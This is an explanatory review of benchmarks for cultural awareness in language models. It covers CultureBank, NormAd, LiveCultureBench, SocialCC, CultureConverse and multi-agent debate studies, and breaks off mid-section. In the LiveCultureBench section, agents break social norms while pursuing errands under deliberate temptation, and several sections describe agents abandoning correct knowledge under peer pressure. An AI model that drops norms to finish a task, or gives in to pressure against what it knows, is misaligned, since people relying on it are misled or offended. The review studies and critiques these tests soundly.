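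The extraction step has eleven fields: the cultural group, the context, the goal, the actor, the recipient, the relation between them, what each of them does, the topic, any other description, and agreement. The software then drops any cluster with fewer than five comments, since a custom that only one or two people mention may be a personal experience. About 13,000 records reached the moderation step, which reduced them to 11,754. Multiplying the accuracy figures wouldn't give an overall error rate, because a large cluster can still produce a correct record when a few of its comments are misread.

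A comment's agreement score is 1 if it treats the behaviour as normal and 0 if it treats it as taboo. Comments that deny a custom cause a complication. "Japanese people tip" and "Japanese people don't tip" could land in different clusters, so an optional step rewrites the negative statement as the positive one and flips its score from 1 to 0. The agreement level is then

A = (a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ) / n

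where aᵢ is the score of comment i. Suppose a cluster contains ten comments about tipping in Japan. Six people write that nobody tips there, one calls it rude, and one had a tip returned. Another person's tour guide accepted a tip, and the last always leaves a few coins without any trouble. The first eight comments score 0 and the other two score 1, so A = 2/10 = 0.2. With the negative wording, the same comments would give 0.8, so a low level can reflect strong evidence that people *don't* do something. One misread comment would move the level by 0.1, or by 0.2 in a cluster of five. It is also a share of comments, which may differ a lot from the share of Japanese people who hold that view.

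The final descriptor in the tipping example states that in Japan "it is customary for customers to attempt to tip service staff", although this is considered rude or unnecessary there. It adds that staff may return the tip and that the practice is highly controversial. The facts are roughly right, but the descriptor presents a custom of not tipping as a custom of trying to tip, probably because of both the positive rewording and the tourists' comments.

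### Who describes the customs?

The team repeated the process on a random sample of 528,000 Reddit comments and obtained another 11,236 descriptors. The largest sources of relevant comments were the communities AskAnAmerican, france, explainlikeimfive, AskEurope and thenetherlands, so American and Western European perspectives are probably over-represented.

Four researchers checked 200 of the TikTok descriptors. They judged 84.5% to be meaningful, as opposed to generic statements such as that Americans experience culture shock when they travel. They found 93.3% "traceable", meaning that a web search turned up enough related information. Shi and colleagues chose this standard over factual accuracy because the customs are self-reported and the annotators might not belong to the groups described. A widespread stereotype would easily pass this check, and a factual error can pass too. One descriptor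 with an agreement level of 1.0 describes Americans using "chickpeas" and "garbanzo beans" interchangeably, but wrongly identifies "chickpeas", instead of "garbanzo", as the word that came from Spanish.

The hashtags also affect which customs appear. As Shi and colleagues acknowledge, people tend to post about what surprises them, so the collection probably exaggerates striking differences and leaves out ordinary habits. A developer who took Keiko Mori's dinner manners from CultureBank would get the customs that foreigners notice at a Japanese business dinner, but might miss those that Japanese guests take for granted.

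### Turning a custom into a test question

To test a model, Shi and colleagues used a version of Mixtral, trained on 1,000 examples from GPT-4, to write a situation, a client and a question for each descriptor. For the tipping descriptor, the client is a generous American planning a first trip to Japan who asks a travel adviser how to handle tipping without causing misunderstandings. The questions were supposed to approach the custom indirectly, so GPT-4 rated each for relevance and subtlety, and Mixtral revised those that scored too low. People checked 50 of the questions and judged 86% to be properly based on their descriptor.

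The model being tested receives the question and an instruction to be a helpful assistant. The persona describes the client, so the test measures how well the model advises people about a culture, not how well it would act as a member of that culture. Researchers come closer to studying the latter when they give CultureBank's customs to agents in a simulated town.

GPT-4 then judges whether the descriptor follows from the answer. The score is the probability that GPT-4 assigns to "Yes", averaged over all questions and multiplied by 100. Two answers with probabilities of 0.95 and 0.37 would score 66, so a score of 66 doesn't mean that the model got 66% of the questions right.

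The table shows some of the 2024 scores, all for models that their developers have since replaced. The columns group the 1,169 test items by the number of comments each descriptor is based on.

| Model | All items | Over 50 comments (70 items) | 21–50 comments (175 items) | 20 or fewer (924 items) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 7B | 62.5 | 71.2 | 66.0 | 61.2 |
| GPT-4 | 66.1 | 75.8 | 67.9 | 65.0 |
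| Mixtral 8x7B | 66.9 | 73.9 | 67.4 | 66.3 |
| Mixtral 8x7B, tuned on CultureBank | 68.7 | 72.4 | 70.5 | 68.1 |

The scores are close together. Llama 2 7B, a small model, came within four points of GPT-4, which was far stronger on most tests of the time. Shi and colleagues noticed that GPT-4 knew a lot about various cultures but often failed to use that knowledge, giving clients in very different places the same template of advice. If so, the test detects a failure to apply cultural knowledge, which a quiz would miss.

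CultureBank also quizzed models on whether most members of a group would agree with a behaviour. GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 by 65.4 to 58.9 on a measure that weights "yes" and "no" items equally. Part of the reason is that the expected answer was "yes" only if the agreement level was above 0.5. A descriptor that tipping is uncommon in Australia has a level of exactly 0.5, so the expected answer was that most Australians would not agree.

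Tuning Mixtral on CultureBank raised its overall score by 1.8 points, mostly through gains on the rarer customs. Two human evaluators preferred the tuned model's answers to the original's in 44% of 50 comparisons and rated the answers equal in another 38%. They found the choice difficult, partly because they didn't come from the cultures concerned.

Shi and colleagues then checked whether the training also improved the model's results on two other tests. In GlobalOpinionQA, the model predicts how someone from a given country would answer survey questions. The score is the average of 1 − JSD(P, Q), where P is the model's distribution over the answers, Q is the distribution among real respondents, and JSD (the Jensen–Shannon distance) is zero when the two are identical. In CultureNLI, the model decides whether an American or an Indian would judge that one sentence follows from another.

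The tuned Mixtral in the table improved slightly on the survey questions, from 79.5 to 80.5, but got worse on CultureNLI, from 59.9 to 56.3 for Americans and from 60.8 to 55.4 for Indians. A second version, tuned only to imitate good answers, improved on both tests, but by only 1.6 and 0.5 points on CultureNLI. GPT-4 scored 80.0 and 72.0 on CultureNLI, far ahead of Mixtral, even though the two were level on CultureBank. These tests evidently don't measure a single general cultural awareness.

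### Good answers that don't match

An answer can be sound without entailing the descriptor. One descriptor is about Icelandic parents who let their babies nap outdoors in the cold. The client has just moved to Reykjavik from a warm country and worries about colleagues' small children playing or napping outside at a team event. "Leave it to the parents, and mention your worry privately if it persists" is sensible advice, but it entails nothing about what Icelandic parents usually do.

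The reverse also happens. Shi and colleagues compare two answers to a health-conscious traveller who wants to enjoy European dairy products safely. GPT-4 gave ten generic tips, including one to check that products are pasteurised. The tuned model's answer was more specific: it recommended French shops that sell raw-milk cheese, claiming that ageing eliminates any harmful bacteria, although ageing does not do so reliably. It also listed Parma ham as a dairy product. The evaluators preferred specific answers like this to generic guidelines, but the generic tips were better for a question about food safety.

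An answer can get a low entailment score either by contradicting a custom or by never mentioning it. *CultureForest* (2026), a test with its own set of norms, separates these cases. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro violated the relevant norm in fewer than 1% of their open-ended answers. They satisfied it in 66 to 74%, and the other 26 to 33% were neutral. If CultureBank answers are similar, models lose most of their points by not mentioning the custom and very few by contradicting it.

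More recent CultureBank scores raise the same problem. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *NORMCRAFT*, selected 1,885 of its questions and had GPT-5.6 Luna list the claims about norms in each answer. They calculated two scores:

- coverage: the share of answers in which at least one claim matches the descriptor
- faithfulness: the share of an answer's claims that match, averaged over all answers

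Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, had a coverage of 81.3% and a faithfulness of 17.2%. An answer with six recommendations, one of which matches the reference descriptors, gets a faithfulness of 17% even if the other five are excellent. Zhang and colleagues warn that the descriptors may omit valid alternative practices. Fine-tuning on other cultural scenarios doubled the model's faithfulness to 34.9% and lowered its coverage to 78.7%. A model that had only learned to make fewer recommendations could show the same pattern.

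Their results also show that cultural grounding can reduce coverage, a risk for developers who use it. Coverage fell from 81.3% to 45.3% when a keyword search added three norms from a different collection to each prompt. The retrieved norms presumably often had little to do with the question, and the model followed them anyway.

### Can a language model judge the answers?

Studies in this field often use LLMs as judges. *CURE* (2025), for example, ran ten models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4, on 1,000 items each from CultureBank and three other tests. GPT-5 then graded the reasoning in their answers.

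Such grades vary a lot in reliability. *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (2026) compared Gemini 2.0 Flash's grades with a human annotator's on 1,238 answers. On two of the four criteria, Gemini's average scores were about ten times the annotator's (0.57 and 0.51, against 0.05 for both), and Gemini and the annotator agreed little more than they would by chance. *DIWALI* (2025) likewise found that two small models rated texts adapted for Indian readers as more culturally relevant than human evaluators did.

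*CRISP* (2026), which gave its judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, the relevant norm along with each answer, had better results. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the judge's agreement with human raters was 0.73, and the raters' agreement with one another was 0.70. The reference norm may be only part of the reason, because GPT-5.6 Sol is a much stronger model than the other judges. CultureBank's judge also has a reference, so the descriptors are a more likely weak point than GPT-4's reading of them, since a judge can match an answer perfectly to a descriptor of a custom that doesn't exist.

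### NormAd and the missing rule

*NormAd* (Rao, Yerukola and colleagues, 2024) has models judge whether behaviour in a short story is socially acceptable, which avoids open-ended answers. It uses etiquette norms for 75 countries from the Cultural Atlas, an Australian educational resource based on community interviews and expert review. GPT-4 turned these norms into about 2,600 stories. In one, Michael finishes everything on his plate at a friend's dinner party to show how much he enjoyed the meal. This is not acceptable in Egypt, where leaving a little food shows appreciation and signals abundance.

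The model can answer "yes", "no" or "neither". The prompt gives the rule itself, the country with a general value (here, respect for the host's effort), or the country alone. *When "Neutral" Means Irrelevant* (Singh, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on a corrected version with 2,615 stories. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Who answered | Rule | Country and value | Country only |
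| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best models in the 2024 study | up to 87.6 | 59–63 | 51–56 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 89.5 | 62.6 | 55.9 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 92.8 | 71.5 | 65.3 |
| People | 95.6 | 91.6 | not tested |

The human score for country and value comes from only 36 stories, set in India, China and South Korea and judged by students from those countries. Even so, models seem far behind people and seem to have improved little in two years.

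Most of this gap comes from the way the test works. In 797 of the stories, the correct answer is "neither" because the accompanying rule is unrelated to the story. In one, a guest greets her host and thanks her before leaving, while the rule is about dressing neatly. "Neither" makes sense if the model is given that rule. In the country-only version, the model gets only the story and the word "Peru", so "yes" would be a natural answer, but the test counts it as wrong.

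Given only the country as context, Gemini 3.8 Flash got none of these 797 stories right and GPT-5.6 Luna got 1%. Their published scores imply that Gemini judged about 94% of the other 1,818 correctly and GPT-5.6 Luna about 80%. A model that never answered "neither" could score at most 1,818 / 2,615 = 69.5%, so Gemini's 65.3% is close to the maximum for such a model. GPT-5.6 Luna has a more genuine weakness, since it recognised only 62% of the violations.

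Singh and colleagues recommend asking two separate questions, whether the rule applies and whether the behaviour conforms to it. They measured each with

J = sensitivity + specificity − 1

which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect answers. With only the country shown, Gemini scored 0.88 on conformity and 0.15 on whether the rule applied, and GPT-5.6 Luna scored 0.57 and 0.11. Small models mixed up the two questions even when they could see the rule. A small Gemma 4 model was 56 percentage points more likely to answer that a relevant rule didn't apply if the character had broken it. This matters for anyone who uses NormAd's overall accuracy to compare systems, including the researchers who have tested debates between agents on it.

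Surveys of residents avoid the problem of the hidden rule because the answer key is what people in the society said. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro's judgements correlated with those of a society's residents at 0.79 to 0.91, depending on the region, and Claude Opus 4.6's at 0.76 to 0.87. These correlations are high, but a model could score fairly well by giving every country the same answers, since some behaviour is considered inappropriate almost everywhere.

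### CulturalPersonas and the wrong comparison

CulturalPersonas comes closer to testing personas, because the model has to answer as a person from a particular country. The test, from *Can LLMs Express Personality Across Cultures?* (Dey, Khanter and colleagues, 2025), covers Brazil, India, Japan, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and the United States. For each country, GPT-4o drew ten norms from 30 academic articles, wrote ten scenarios for each norm, and added one question per scenario for each of the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). There are 500 questions per country and 3,000 in total.

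In a Brazilian scenario, a footballer misses a crucial shot in a local game in Rio. The question on agreeableness is how he might win back his team's trust, and the options range from openly admitting the mistake to avoiding eye contact. For each country, two students who had grown up there checked all its norms and a sample of the scenarios and questions.

Three small models (GPT-4o mini, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B) answered as someone "born and raised" in the country who followed two of its norms. Dey and colleagues converted the answers to trait scores from 1 to 5 and compared them with the scores of real people who had taken a standard personality questionnaire. They measured the difference with the Wasserstein distance, the average amount scores would have to shift to turn one distribution into the other. If every simulated person scored one point too high, the distance would be 1. For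 comparison, the real American and Brazilian distributions were 0.31 apart on openness and 0.85 apart on conscientiousness.

The models' distributions were closer to the human ones with CulturalPersonas than with any of five other personality tests. Averaged over the models, the distance between the two was 12 to 34% smaller with multiple-choice answers, depending on the country and the other test, and 4 to 17% smaller with free-form answers. The cultural prompt contributed to this, as removing the country and its norms from the prompt increased the distance for Brazil by 31.2%.

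The smaller distance doesn't show that CulturalPersonas is a better test, although Dey and colleagues treat it as evidence of that. Models can look more human on a test without being measured more accurately. The people rated general statements about themselves, while the models chose what to do in a particular scene, so part of any difference or similarity comes from the questions. Yet three of the five rival tests also consist of general statements, including the questionnaire the people took, and the models matched people less well on all three.

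The comparison samples are also uneven, with 212,625 people from the United States, 398 from Japan and 98 from Saudi Arabia. The simulated populations consist of repeated random draws from one model's answer probabilities, so their spread reflects the model's uncertainty about each question rather than differences between individuals. A fairer test would present some of the same scenarios to people in all six countries.

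## Do agents keep to cultural norms while pursuing a goal?

An agent that knows a custom may still ignore it while pursuing a goal. In *LiveCultureBench*, Pham, Qu and colleagues (2026) gave agents a nationality and a day of errands in a simulated town, where other residents tried to tempt them into breaking their country's norms. The agents completed most of their errands but followed the norms much less reliably, especially when they dealt with people from several cultures. It is less clear whether they broke the norms in order to finish their errands, or whether they should have followed those norms.

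### A day in a simulated town

The town has 1,000 residents and 110 locations, such as apartments, offices, restaurants and parks. Pham and colleagues drew the residents' ages, genders, nationalities and occupations from census figures for Melbourne, then linked the residents as relatives, colleagues, classmates or friends. Each run tests one resident, called the target. A language model writes a goal for the target's day, such as balancing work with an active social life, and a list of subtasks with places and preferred times.

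The day starts at 7:00 and can last until 22:00. At each step, the target moves, talks to someone, uses its phone, waits, or does something specific to the location, such as ordering food. A step takes half an hour, or five minutes during a conversation, and a run ends after 30 steps if the target hasn't finished by then. Nine models from 2024 and 2025 each played all 1,000 residents in turn.

Every location has a list of norms from CultureBank, and only those for the target's nationality count. The other residents can see these norms, and their instructions include the line "Try to entice the target agent into violating these norms." The target is told its nationality but not the norms, which it has to infer. Its prompt also says that it doesn't need to be polite all the time.

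### Scoring one step

After each step, an LLM judge marks every norm on the target's list as violated (1) or not (0). The violation rate at step t is

Vₜ = (v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ) / n

where n is the number of norms that apply to the target at that location and vᵢ is the mark for norm i. If no norms apply, Vₜ is 0. The score for the day is the average of Vₜ over all steps.

Suppose a German accountant is having lunch with colleagues at a restaurant that has four norms for Germans (invented here): greet the staff, wait until everyone has food, keep your voice down, and round up the bill. A colleague says the soup is getting cold, and the accountant starts before the others have their food. This breaks one of the four norms, so Vₜ = (0 + 1 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 0.25. With 40 norms on the list, the same lapse would add only 0.025. The norm about the bill counts as kept even though the bill hasn't arrived,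 so an agent that stayed silent and did nothing all day would probably get an excellent score.

Pham and colleagues report their results as "norm adherence", which they don't define. It could be one minus the violation rate, but some scores are as low as 0.09, and it's hard to see how an agent could break 91% of a location's norms at once. More plausibly, it is the share of steps without any violation. An agent with a 2% chance of breaking each of 40 norms would complete only 45% of steps without a violation (0.98⁴⁰). The scores are therefore more useful for comparing conditions than for judging how badly agents behave.

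### More cultures, less adherence

The table compares runs in which the target dealt with residents from one culture and from seven.

| Model | Norm adherence, one culture | Norm adherence, seven | Goal completion, one culture | Goal completion, seven |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 0.51 | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.69 | 0.41 | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.57 | 0.32 | 0.79 | 0.76 |
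| Qwen3 14B | 0.52 | 0.15 | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.55 | 0.28 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.39 | 0.18 | 0.87 | 0.83 |

On average, norm adherence fell from 0.52 to 0.32, while goal completion fell only from 0.80 to 0.75. Pham and colleagues say Llama 3 8B declined most, but it declined by 0.12 and Qwen3 14B by 0.37. Average adherence was still 0.48 with three cultures, and scores varied irregularly with more. Ministral 3 14B, for example, scored 0.16 with five cultures and 0.40 with six, perhaps because few runs involved that many.

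Adherence also varied by location. Averaged over the nine models, it was 0.57 in apartments, 0.55 in parks and 0.51 in gyms, but only 0.40 to 0.44 in offices, hospitals, restaurants, shopping malls and schools. Pham and colleagues suggest that people at home mostly meet relatives from their own culture and that park norms are easy to follow. Residents may also have fewer chances to offend anyone in parks, where the location-specific actions are taking a walk and sitting on a bench.

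Models from the same family tended to do well or badly on the same cultures. Pham and colleagues attribute this to shared training data that favours some cultures, such as British, German and Chinese. All the models scored poorly when playing Scottish and Filipino residents, though the town would have only about 19 Filipinos, based on its population shares.

### Did the agents trade norms for results?

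Pham and colleagues conclude that agents are willing to sacrifice cultural appropriateness to complete a task. That conclusion requires evidence that breaking a norm helped with the task, and their averages don't show whether it did. An agent that was rude for no benefit would produce the same pattern. There is also no clear trade-off across models between goal completion and norm adherence. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest on both, and Llama 3 8B scored lowest on goal completion and, in the one-culture runs, on adherence too.

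The effect of cultural diversity could also come from the number of people the target meets. Each colleague is one more person trying to tempt the target, and meeting people from seven cultures requires meeting at least seven people. Only the target's own national norms count, so a Greek colleague adds no Greek rules for a German target to follow. Finding out which matters would require varying the number of people and the number of cultures separately.

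It also lacks a condition in which nobody tempts the target and one in which the target can see the norms. Low adherence could therefore come from not knowing the norms, giving in to pressure, or following the instruction about politeness. Pressure is a plausible cause because models can abandon correct cultural knowledge when someone contradicts it. *The Culture Within* (2026) studied cases in which a model answered correctly when given a country's name but changed its answer when the prompt stated the opposite norm, such as that people there open gifts immediately.

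### Whose norms apply in Melbourne?

The "nationalities" that Pham and colleagues list for the town are ancestries. Their shares exactly match the ancestries that people in Melbourne reported in the Australian Bureau of Statistics' *2021 Census All persons QuickStats*: 24.8% English, 22.5% Australian, 8.8% Chinese, 8.2% Irish and 6.9% Scottish. Only 2.7% of Melbourne's people were born in England, while 58.8% were born in Australia. According to the Bureau's *People in Greater Melbourne who were born in Scotland*, 350,211 (86%) of the 408,482 people with Irish ancestry in Greater Melbourne were born in Australia.

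Most of the real people behind the town's "Irish" residents are therefore Australian-born, yet the test holds the residents to Irish norms at work and in the shops. Even a recent immigrant might reasonably adopt local manners. The target can't easily do so, because its prompt describes the town only as a small city and doesn't say which customs are local. *ScopeBench* (2026), which tests whether newer models know where a norm stops applying, concludes that no current frontier model handles this reliably.

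Some information is also lost when CultureBank's customs become the town's norms. CultureBank gives each custom an agreement level, the share of comments that treat it as normal. Pham and colleagues describe norms only as rules in plain language and mention no filter or weight for agreement, and the judge has to answer yes or no. If a custom with an agreement level of 0.5 were on a restaurant's list, the judge could find that a resident broke a custom that only half the comments treat as normal. Other CultureBank entries can't be violated because they aren't rules. One records that some people in South Africa are frustrated at having to calculate prices and taxes separately.

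Language models wrote CultureBank's entries, and Shi and colleagues had people check only samples of them, but Pham and colleagues call its norms high-quality and human-annotated. Pham and colleagues also count 23,798 norms for 11 cultures, while the whole of CultureBank has only 22,990 entries for many more groups. Some entries must have become several norms, or some norms must come from elsewhere.

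Pham and colleagues recognise part of the problem. They warn against treating culture as a fixed, uniform set of rules, call nationality a simplified proxy for it, and acknowledge that the norms may not reflect the experience of diasporas. They also say the scores are not statements about real people or advice on correct behaviour.

*CCBENCH* (2026), a test built on health questions, specifies which values each persona holds or rejects, so personas from the same country don't all follow every norm. A persona's adherence to a norm is the average over the values behind that norm, sorted into three levels. For example, hesitating to ask questions is linked to two Afghan values, so a persona that holds only one of them would have an average halfway between full adherence and none.

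### Noticing a problem without a hint

*SocialCC* (Wu, Lian and colleagues, 2025) tests whether agents use what they know about a culture. It has 3,060 scenarios covering 60 countries, in which two agents with personas discuss a plan. One agent knows the relevant custom and proposes something that would break it. If the agent under test agrees, the first agent asks whether the idea might be inappropriate.

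In one dialogue, GPT-4o plays a Japanese student choosing a present for a Japanese classmate. When the other agent suggests lilies, GPT-4o calls it a great idea. It doesn't mention that lilies can be associated with funerals until the other agent asks whether they are suitable for someone from Japan.

The table shows how often several models noticed the conflict unprompted, stated the specific custom, and identified the relevant cultural value.

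| Model | Noticed unprompted | Stated the custom | Identified the value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 | 69.2% | 58.1% | 44.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 68.3% | 52.8% | 41.5% |
| GPT-4o | 44.8% | 60.7% | 31.3% |
| Qwen3 32B | 37.0% | 49.8% | 36.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 30.4% | 20.2% | 24.0% |

Wu and colleagues report a significant gap between the knowledge stored in models and their ability to apply it. The results for GPT-4o and Qwen3 fit this, but the other three models detected more conflicts than they could explain. General caution can make up for missing knowledge. In one of their examples, a model avoids giving chrysanthemums to a Dutch person because it associates them with death in China, but it lacks the knowledge that they have a similar meaning in the Netherlands.

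*SocialCC* also scores how well agents balance task and norm, from 0 to 3. An agent gets 3 for achieving its goal and respecting the culture, and 0 for doing neither. GPT-4.1 got 3 in 57.7% of dialogues, 1 in 42.0% and 2 in only 0.3%. The main text defines a score of 1 as pursuing the goal at the expense of the norm, while the judge's published prompt defines it as respecting the norm but failing to achieve the goal. One of these definitions is probably a mistake, because the judge agreed with human labels 84% of the time on this scale, which would be nearly impossible if the human labelers had used the reverse definitions. Until it's clear which definition is wrong, readers can't tell from the scores whether agents put the task or the norm first.

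Wu and colleagues chose values that more than 80% of a country's respondents shared in the World Values Survey, which is a much firmer basis than five social media comments. But some of these values are prejudices, such as not wanting homosexuals or people with AIDS as neighbours, so an agent may lose points for rightly declining to go along with them.

### Helping a user with unstated norms

The agents in the first two tests play members of a culture or their acquaintances. *CultureConverse* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) instead tests assistants that help a simulated user from one of 58 groups in ten East and Southeast Asian regions.

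The user reveals their situation over several turns. A hidden list sets out what a good answer should include and which taboos and safety rules it must not break. Some details of the scenario are visible only to the judge and the user's simulator.

In one conversation, a Malaysian Chinese father is arranging a morning tea ceremony at a hotel before his child's wedding. The assistant drafts a clause that lets him bring ritual items but leaves out fire safety, which he has to point out because he plans to burn incense. The ritual, the hotel's rules and his wish for a quick written agreement all matter in this exchange.

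Tan and colleagues ran 14,610 conversations with each of 18 models. On average, the models avoided every listed taboo and safety problem in 81.2% of conversations. GPT-5.4 did best, at 91.0%, and a small Mistral model did worst, at 68.4%. These rates aren't comparable with the adherence scores in *LiveCultureBench*, where other agents tried to cause violations.

Avoiding taboos didn't seem to require being less helpful. GPT-5.4 and GPT-OSS-120B were almost equally helpful (3.58 and 3.60 out of 5), but GPT-OSS-120B avoided problems in only 79.4% of conversations. Llama 4 Maverick was the least helpful model, at 2.77, but about average at avoiding problems. Showing the assistant the hidden criteria and taboos raised the rate of problem-free conversations by 5.5 points, so missing information explains some of the failures but probably not all.

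People may also hold an AI assistant to different norms than a human. *Cultural Compass* (2026) cites earlier findings that people expect less reciprocity from an AI agent than from another human, and that these expectations vary between cultures. So an agent that perfectly imitates a polite local might still not behave as users there want an AI to.

### How reliable are the judges?

All three tests depend on an LLM judge. For *LiveCultureBench*, Pham and colleagues compared the judge's verdicts with human labels on 200 cases for each of five tasks. Of the norm violations the judge reported, 87.9% were real (precision), and it found 90.9% of the real ones (recall). The F1 score, which combines the two, was 89.4, the lowest of the five tasks.

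False alarms could be a bigger problem in the town than these figures suggest. If half of the 200 test cases were violations, the judge would have caught about 91 of those 100 and wrongly flagged about 12 of the other 100. If a resident keeps 95 of every 100 norms, the same error rates would produce about 12 false alarms for every four or five violations caught.

Pham and colleagues also used conformal prediction, a way of attaching a statistical guarantee to a model's output. They adapted a method from Quach, Fisch and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Language Modeling*, which draws several answers from a model, discards poor ones, and stops when the set is likely to contain at least one acceptable answer. Another 200 human-labelled cases per task determine when to discard and when to stop. As *An Empirical Study of Conformal Prediction in LLM with ASP Scaffolds* (2025) describes the guarantee,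 the expected loss stays within a chosen bound with a chosen probability:

P(E[L(C)] ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ

Here C is the set of judgments, and L is 1 if none of them matches the human label and 0 otherwise. ε is the error rate the user will accept, and δ is the chance that an unlucky calibration sample breaks the guarantee. In six tests with ε between 0.05 and 0.35, the average loss never exceeded the target.

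This guarantee applies to the set of answers rather than to any single verdict. On a yes-or-no question, a set that contains both answers always includes the right one, but it doesn't settle whether the agent broke the norm. Such a set could flag a case for human review. The guarantee also depends on new cases resembling the calibration cases. It covers only agreement with the human labels, so it can't correct a norm that was wrong to begin with.

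The scores in *CultureConverse* may favour GPT-5 mini, which simulates the user, scores the conversations and also got the highest score for overall assistance. Tan and colleagues checked its scores against those of 42 annotators from the relevant regions. GPT-5 mini was within one point of the human consensus 90.1% of the time, while pairs of humans were within one point of each other 87.5% of the time. Agreement within one point is a lenient standard on a five-point scale, since a judge that always answered 4 would be within one point of every 3, 4 and 5. The 1,250 conversations in the check also came from the version in which the assistant could see the normally hidden criteria, so they probably contained fewer violations than the benchmark's usual conversations.

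A judge can agree with people overall and still fail in particular places, so *JuICE* (2026) compares judges with people's marks on specific passages. In *ScopeBench*, GPT-5.5 agreed with human labels on 91% of harmful answers but 80% of evasive ones. In *CURE*, the judge and people disagreed strongly on 78 of 400 answers, and about a third of those involved ambiguous conflicts between norms. Tests that set a task against a norm are likely to produce many such conflicts.

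## Do groups of agents with different assigned cultures give better answers?

GPT-4o answers eggs, toast or cereal when asked what people usually eat for breakfast. A group of agents playing people from five regions might correct this, because most of them would first name other foods. Experiments give this idea some support, but the measured gain depends heavily on which model judges the answers, and discussion tends to reduce the differences between the agents. Debate between different models also raises accuracy, even without cultural personas.

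### Five nationalities in one discussion

Baltaji, Hemmatian and Varshney (2024), in *Persona Inconstancy in Multi-Agent LLM Collaboration*, ran an early test with GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI has since replaced. They took questions on international affairs from GlobalOpinionQA, such as whether to admit Ukraine to the European Union within ten years. They first dropped agents whose answers didn't fit their country's survey results. Five agents, each playing a person from a different country, then answered a question in private, discussed it as a group, and answered in private again. A chat manager (another agent) chose who spoke in the discussion and reported the group's answer. In one version of the instructions, agents had to defend their own views, and in another they had to collaborate.

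To measure how much a group disagreed at the start, Baltaji and colleagues used Shannon entropy:

S = −Σ p(o) log₂ p(o)

where p(o) is the share of agents that gave answer o. If four agents favour admitting Ukraine and one opposes it, S = −(0.8 × log₂ 0.8) − (0.2 × log₂ 0.2) = 0.26 + 0.46 = 0.72 bits. A unanimous group has an entropy of 0, and five agents with five different answers have the maximum of 2.32 bits. The table shows how private answers changed after a debate.

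| Initial split | Agents | Changed their answer | Share of those who now matched the group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5–0 | Everyone | 14.5% | 59.8% |
| 4–1 | Lone dissenter | 46.0% | 88.2% |
| 4–1 | Majority | 31.3% | 67.9% |
| 3–2 | Minority | 43.5% | 79.1% |
| 3–2 | Majority | 31.3% | 69.2% |
| All different | Everyone | 74.4% | 69.7% |

Baltaji and colleagues interpret the lone dissenters' behaviour as conformity under peer pressure, like that in Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s. Having an ally helps people resist the pressure, but it made little difference to the agents, which changed their answer almost as often with an ally (44%) as without one (46%). Baltaji and colleagues suggest that the model treats the other speakers as text in its prompt, so an opinion's influence is roughly proportional to how often it appears.

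### How much of this was peer pressure?

The 14.5% for unanimous groups is probably too low a baseline. Those groups may have had easier questions, on which the model's answers were stable anyway. In the four-to-one groups, 31% of the agents in the majority also changed their answers, although no majority disagreed with them.

An agent can also be a lone dissenter by chance. Suppose a persona favours admitting Ukraine 80% of the time. If its first answer happens to be "oppose", asking again will reverse that answer 80% of the time, even without a discussion. Baltaji and colleagues did not have agents answer twice without a discussion in between, so their figures mix this effect with real influence. The 88% is also an imperfect measure of influence, because on a question with two options, like the one about Ukraine, a lone dissenter who changes can only move to the majority's answer.

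*Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026), which mainly tested GPT-4o on multiple-choice questions, uses a stricter definition. It counts a switch as strict conformity only if the agent keeps its original answer when it reconsiders the question alone.

The first speaker had an outsize influence on the group's answer, though less in debates than in collaboration. First speakers also tended to change their own view before anyone else had spoken, and did so more often in groups that disagreed more. Baltaji and colleagues think that just mentioning the other nationalities put pressure on first speakers. A simpler explanation is that groups disagree most on questions where the model's answers are least stable, so the first speaker often answers differently when asked again.

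In the results table, lone dissenters who kept their private answer voiced a different one during the debate 73% of the time. I wouldn't put much weight on this measure as evidence of pressure to conform, because the figure is 84% for unanimous groups, where nobody had a dissenting view to hide.

### Agents that changed nationality

In collaborative discussions, about one message in 200 showed a form of persona drift in which an agent claimed a nationality that wasn't its own. In debates, the rate was 0.018%, or about one message in 5,500, although the paper elsewhere gives one in 2,000. In the debate about Ukraine, the Spanish agent began a message with "As the French agent", and the summary then listed a French position and no Spanish one. The researchers searched for phrases of this form, so they would have missed subtler lapses.

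A few final answers matched neither the agents' first answers nor anything said in the discussion. These made up 1.1% of final answers, apparently in the debates, and 1.64% after collaboration.

According to the paper's abstract, telling agents to debate increases inconstancy, but both of these rates were lower in debates. Lone dissenters also changed their answer less often after debating (46%) than after collaborating (51%), and first speakers changed their view less often. On this evidence, developers who want agents to keep their assigned positions should tell them to defend those positions.

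Newer experiments have tested parts of this question, mostly without national personas. *The Social Laboratory* (2025) found that debating agents tended to converge on contentious topics as much as on milder ones, and that a moderator with a "consensus builder" persona increased agreement further. In *Can AI agents make law?* (2026), agents with different personas drafted a constitution, and speaking order affected only the first persona's influence. One persona, the Hegemon, was meant to be adversarial, but in two of the six model families its proposals were indistinguishable from cooperative ones even before the debate began. An agent that seems to give in to a group may therefore never have held its assigned position.

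### Different personas or different models?

A group can get its diversity from its prompts or from the models behind them. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Alignment*, measured both kinds. Five agents, assigned to Brazil, China, Mexico, Nigeria and New Zealand, answered 223 questions from the World Values Survey. The distance between two agents with answers x and y is

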